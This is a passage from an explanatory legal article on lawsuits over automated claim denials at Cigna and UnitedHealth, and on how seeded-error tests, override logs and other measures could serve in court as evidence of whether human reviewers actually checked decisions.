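Three of the six plaintiffs lost most of their claims because a Cigna medical officer declared that every PxDx denial produced a particular letter and that their files contained no such letter. The plaintiffs alleged that Cigna often hid its use of the system, but they needed evidence to rebut the declaration and offered none, so the judge accepted it. The judge also dismissed all six plaintiffs' claims for unpaid benefits because they had not identified plan terms that entitled them to the money.

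In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and said its medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. It did not say that they read the patient's medical records. Doctors who don't read the records could notice every wrong diagnosis code and still never find out that a patient needed the treatment. A court therefore has to decide which errors the reviewer was supposed to catch before it can use a detection rate.

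By August 2026 the case had two named plaintiffs left, after both sides agreed in a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) to dismiss a third. Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents and its witnesses had begun testifying under oath, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Under the proposed timetable, the plaintiffs would ask the court in late October 2026 to let them represent everyone in the same position, and arguments on that request would run until March 2027. An earlier order set the trial for November 2027. A similar case against Cigna is under way in Connecticut.

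### The records UnitedHealth must hand over

The suit against UnitedHealth concerns nH Predict, software that estimates how long patients will need care. The remaining claims are for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith. UnitedHealth's documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions, and the plaintiffs allege that the company used AI instead.

UnitedHealth wanted to begin with the narrow question of whether software had replaced doctors in the named plaintiffs' cases, but the court refused. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) gave the plaintiffs access to much broader evidence of how the reviewers worked. UnitedHealth must produce performance evaluations and records of pay and discipline since November 2017 for the care coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations.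 It must also hand over documents from its AI Review Board about the oversight of nH Predict and identify the board's members. It must name the people who decided to end coverage, including those who did not handle the named plaintiffs' cases.

These records could show whether managers rewarded staff for following the software or punished them for departing from it, and could also show changes over time. The order cites a Senate report's finding that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using nH Predict and the company behind it. The judge treated information from before the change as possible circumstantial evidence. A higher denial rate alone would not show that doctors had stopped checking, since the company might have adopted a stricter policy.

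Under the order, UnitedHealth does not have to produce the software's source code or its internal investigations of other AI tools. As of September 2026, the case was still at the evidence-gathering stage. The *Scheduling Order* (2026) from the US District Court for the District of Minnesota gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to identify their experts.

### A planted-error result as evidence

Neither court has yet ruled on a seeded-error test in the insurance cases, so this section applies general American rules of evidence to a new kind of result. An expert would normally present the test result. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the side that calls the expert to show the judge that the testimony will probably help the court, rests on enough data and applies reliable methods properly. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court listed questions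 that judges can ask about a method, including whether anyone has tested it and what its known or potential error rate is.

"Error rate" could easily cause confusion here. If reviewers miss 40 of 100 planted errors, their miss rate is 40 per cent. The error rate a court considers under *Daubert* is how often the expert's own method gives a wrong answer, which here means how far the test's result might be from the reviewers' true performance on real cases. A crime laboratory's blind tests avoid this confusion because they measure the examiners who testify as experts.

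An expert in the benefits-office example could say with some confidence that reviewers catch between 50 and 70 per cent of errors like the planted ones. To say the same about real errors, the expert would need a blind re-review or other evidence that the planted errors were as hard to spot as real ones. The other side would also ask who chose the errors, whether reviewers recognised them and how many earlier tests the office had run.

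Rule 406 also lets a court hear evidence of an organisation's routine practice to prove that it acted the same way on a particular occasion. The committee that drafted the rule named adequate sampling and uniform behaviour as key factors in deciding what counts as routine, but set no numerical threshold. A log showing that reviewers opened the payslip in 98 of 100 planted cases looks like evidence of a routine. A 60 per cent detection rate only measures how often reviewers catch the errors, so it doesn't show what they regularly do. Claimants could use the same rule against a firm if former staff described signing denials in batches every day.

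Getting the results may be the easier part. In American civil cases, each side can demand material that is relevant and proportionate to the dispute, even if it would not be admissible at trial. For example, in *Rowell v. Aviza Technology Health and Welfare Plan et al*, in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, a claimant asked how often three companies' medical reviewers had found people not disabled each year. After the UnitedHealth order, it would be hard to argue that a direct test of the reviewers was irrelevant.

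A firm might claim that its test is confidential because lawyers were involved. Attorney-client privilege protects communications made to get legal advice, and a related rule protects material prepared for litigation. A routine quality test may not qualify for either protection. In April 2026, a Tennessee judge upheld a ruling that medical staffing companies had failed to show that their audit documents were privileged, according to Law360's *Magistrate's Ruling Denying Protective Order Affirmed In Insurance Fraud Dispute* (2026). In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), a federal appeals court held that a company's routine safety reviews were not privileged merely because they were self-critical.

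If a firm deliberately gives up privilege over a good test result to show it to the court, a judge can order it to disclose other tests on the same subject, including bad ones, when fairness requires. The court needs to know about every attempt because a team that repeats a test often enough may pass by luck.

### Whether anyone examined this decision

A good average can be weak evidence about one disputed decision. Suppose reviewers examine 95 per cent of cases and catch 95 per cent of the errors in those cases, which is about 90 per cent of all errors. Out of 1,000 wrong outputs, they would never examine 50 and would miss about 48 of the other 950. About 98 wrong decisions would therefore take effect, just over half of them without any review.

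Civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely true than not. If unexamined cases are as likely to be wrong as the others, a claimant who proves that a decision was wrong could therefore argue that probably nobody had looked at it, even though reviewers looked at 95 per cent of all cases. The firm could answer that reviewers would have the same 90 per cent detection rate if they examined every case and missed a tenth of the errors. A seeded-error test alone cannot settle the argument, but a record of which files reviewers opened might.

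Courts are also wary of deciding an individual case on general odds. In *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945), a woman said a bus had forced her car off the road at night. The defendant ran the only licensed bus line on that street, but the Massachusetts court held that this did not prove the bus was the defendant's. By the same reasoning, a firm's detection rate, whether 90 per cent or 10 per cent, should not by itself prove that a doctor did or did not read one patient's file.

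The Supreme Court was more willing to accept averages in *Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo* (2016). Workers at a meat-processing plant wanted pay for the time they spent putting on protective gear, but the company had not recorded it. The court let them rely on the average time in a sample of observations. People suing an insurer might argue that they too can rely on a sample if the insurer kept no useful record of its reviews. But the workers' case rested partly on an employer's legal duty to record working time, so the comparison may fail.

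The evidence a claimant needs depends on what the claimant wants. The surviving federal claim against Cigna seeks, among other things, an order to change how the company handles claims, and evidence about the whole process bears directly on such an order. Someone who wants one refusal reversed needs evidence about that file, such as a reviewer's note from the time that mentions a fact found only in the medical records.

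### When the firm's own test goes badly

Suppose an insurer plants 100 wrongful denials, finds that its doctors stop only 15, and goes on telling customers that a doctor reviews every claim. A court could treat the result as proof that the insurer knew its promise was unreliable. American hearsay rules probably would not keep the result out, because they generally let one side use the other side's statements against it. The insurer's knowledge matters little in a simple breach of contract claim, but it can be decisive in a fraud claim or when a court considers punitive damages.

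Lawyers may therefore advise a firm not to test at all. In the United States this could work for a while, since a firm must preserve relevant evidence once it expects a lawsuit but usually has no duty to create any. But without tests, the firm has little to offer in its defence when claimants present evidence from timestamps and former employees, as they did with Cigna. The advice is worse in the EU, where an organisation that has to demonstrate compliance would have no test results to show.

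The firm's response to a poor result probably matters more than the result itself. It could cut caseloads, stop relying on review for the errors that people miss, and test again. If it makes such changes after a claimant is harmed, Rule 407 generally prevents the claimant from using them to prove that the firm was at fault, but many courts would still let the claimant use the test that led to them. Legislators could encourage testing by briefly limiting the use of results in private lawsuits while a firm fixes the problem, though people harmed in the meantime would lose useful evidence.

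### What each measure can establish

No court has adopted the standards in the table. They are inferences from the rulings above and from the experience of airports, laboratories and offices. Here, a "covert test" means that someone submits a complete false case from outside, while a "seeded error" is placed directly in the reviewers' queue.

| Measure | What it can prove | What it can disprove | How people can manipulate it | Who should run it |
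|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Override log** | Reviewers sometimes use their authority | That a person who never overrides is really reviewing a system with known errors | Overriding at random, or counting trivial edits | The software records it; an outside auditor can read it |
| **Written reasons** | A reviewer considered particular facts in this file | That each case had its own review, if many have identical reasons | Using templates, or writing reasons after a complaint | The reviewer writes them at the time; an auditor samples them |
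| **Time per case** | Very little by itself | That anyone read the file, if the time was too short | Leaving cases open on the screen | The software records it; an outside analyst checks it |
| **Appeal reversals** | Particular decisions were wrong, at least on the evidence at appeal | That wrong decisions are very rare, if reversals are numerous compared with all decisions | Making appeals difficult, or settling strong ones early | An appeal body independent of the firm |
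| **Blind re-review** | Roughly how many wrong decisions get past reviewers | That hardly any do | Choosing easy cases, or revealing the first answer | Outside experts, with a sample the auditor draws |
| **Seeded errors** | The share of similar errors that reviewers catch | That reviewers reliably stop errors of that kind | Planting obvious errors, or repeating the test until they pass | A tester who doesn't answer for the reviewers' results |
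| **Covert tests** | The whole process stopped a realistic false case | That it always stops such cases | Warning staff, or using testers they recognise | A regulator or outside inspector |
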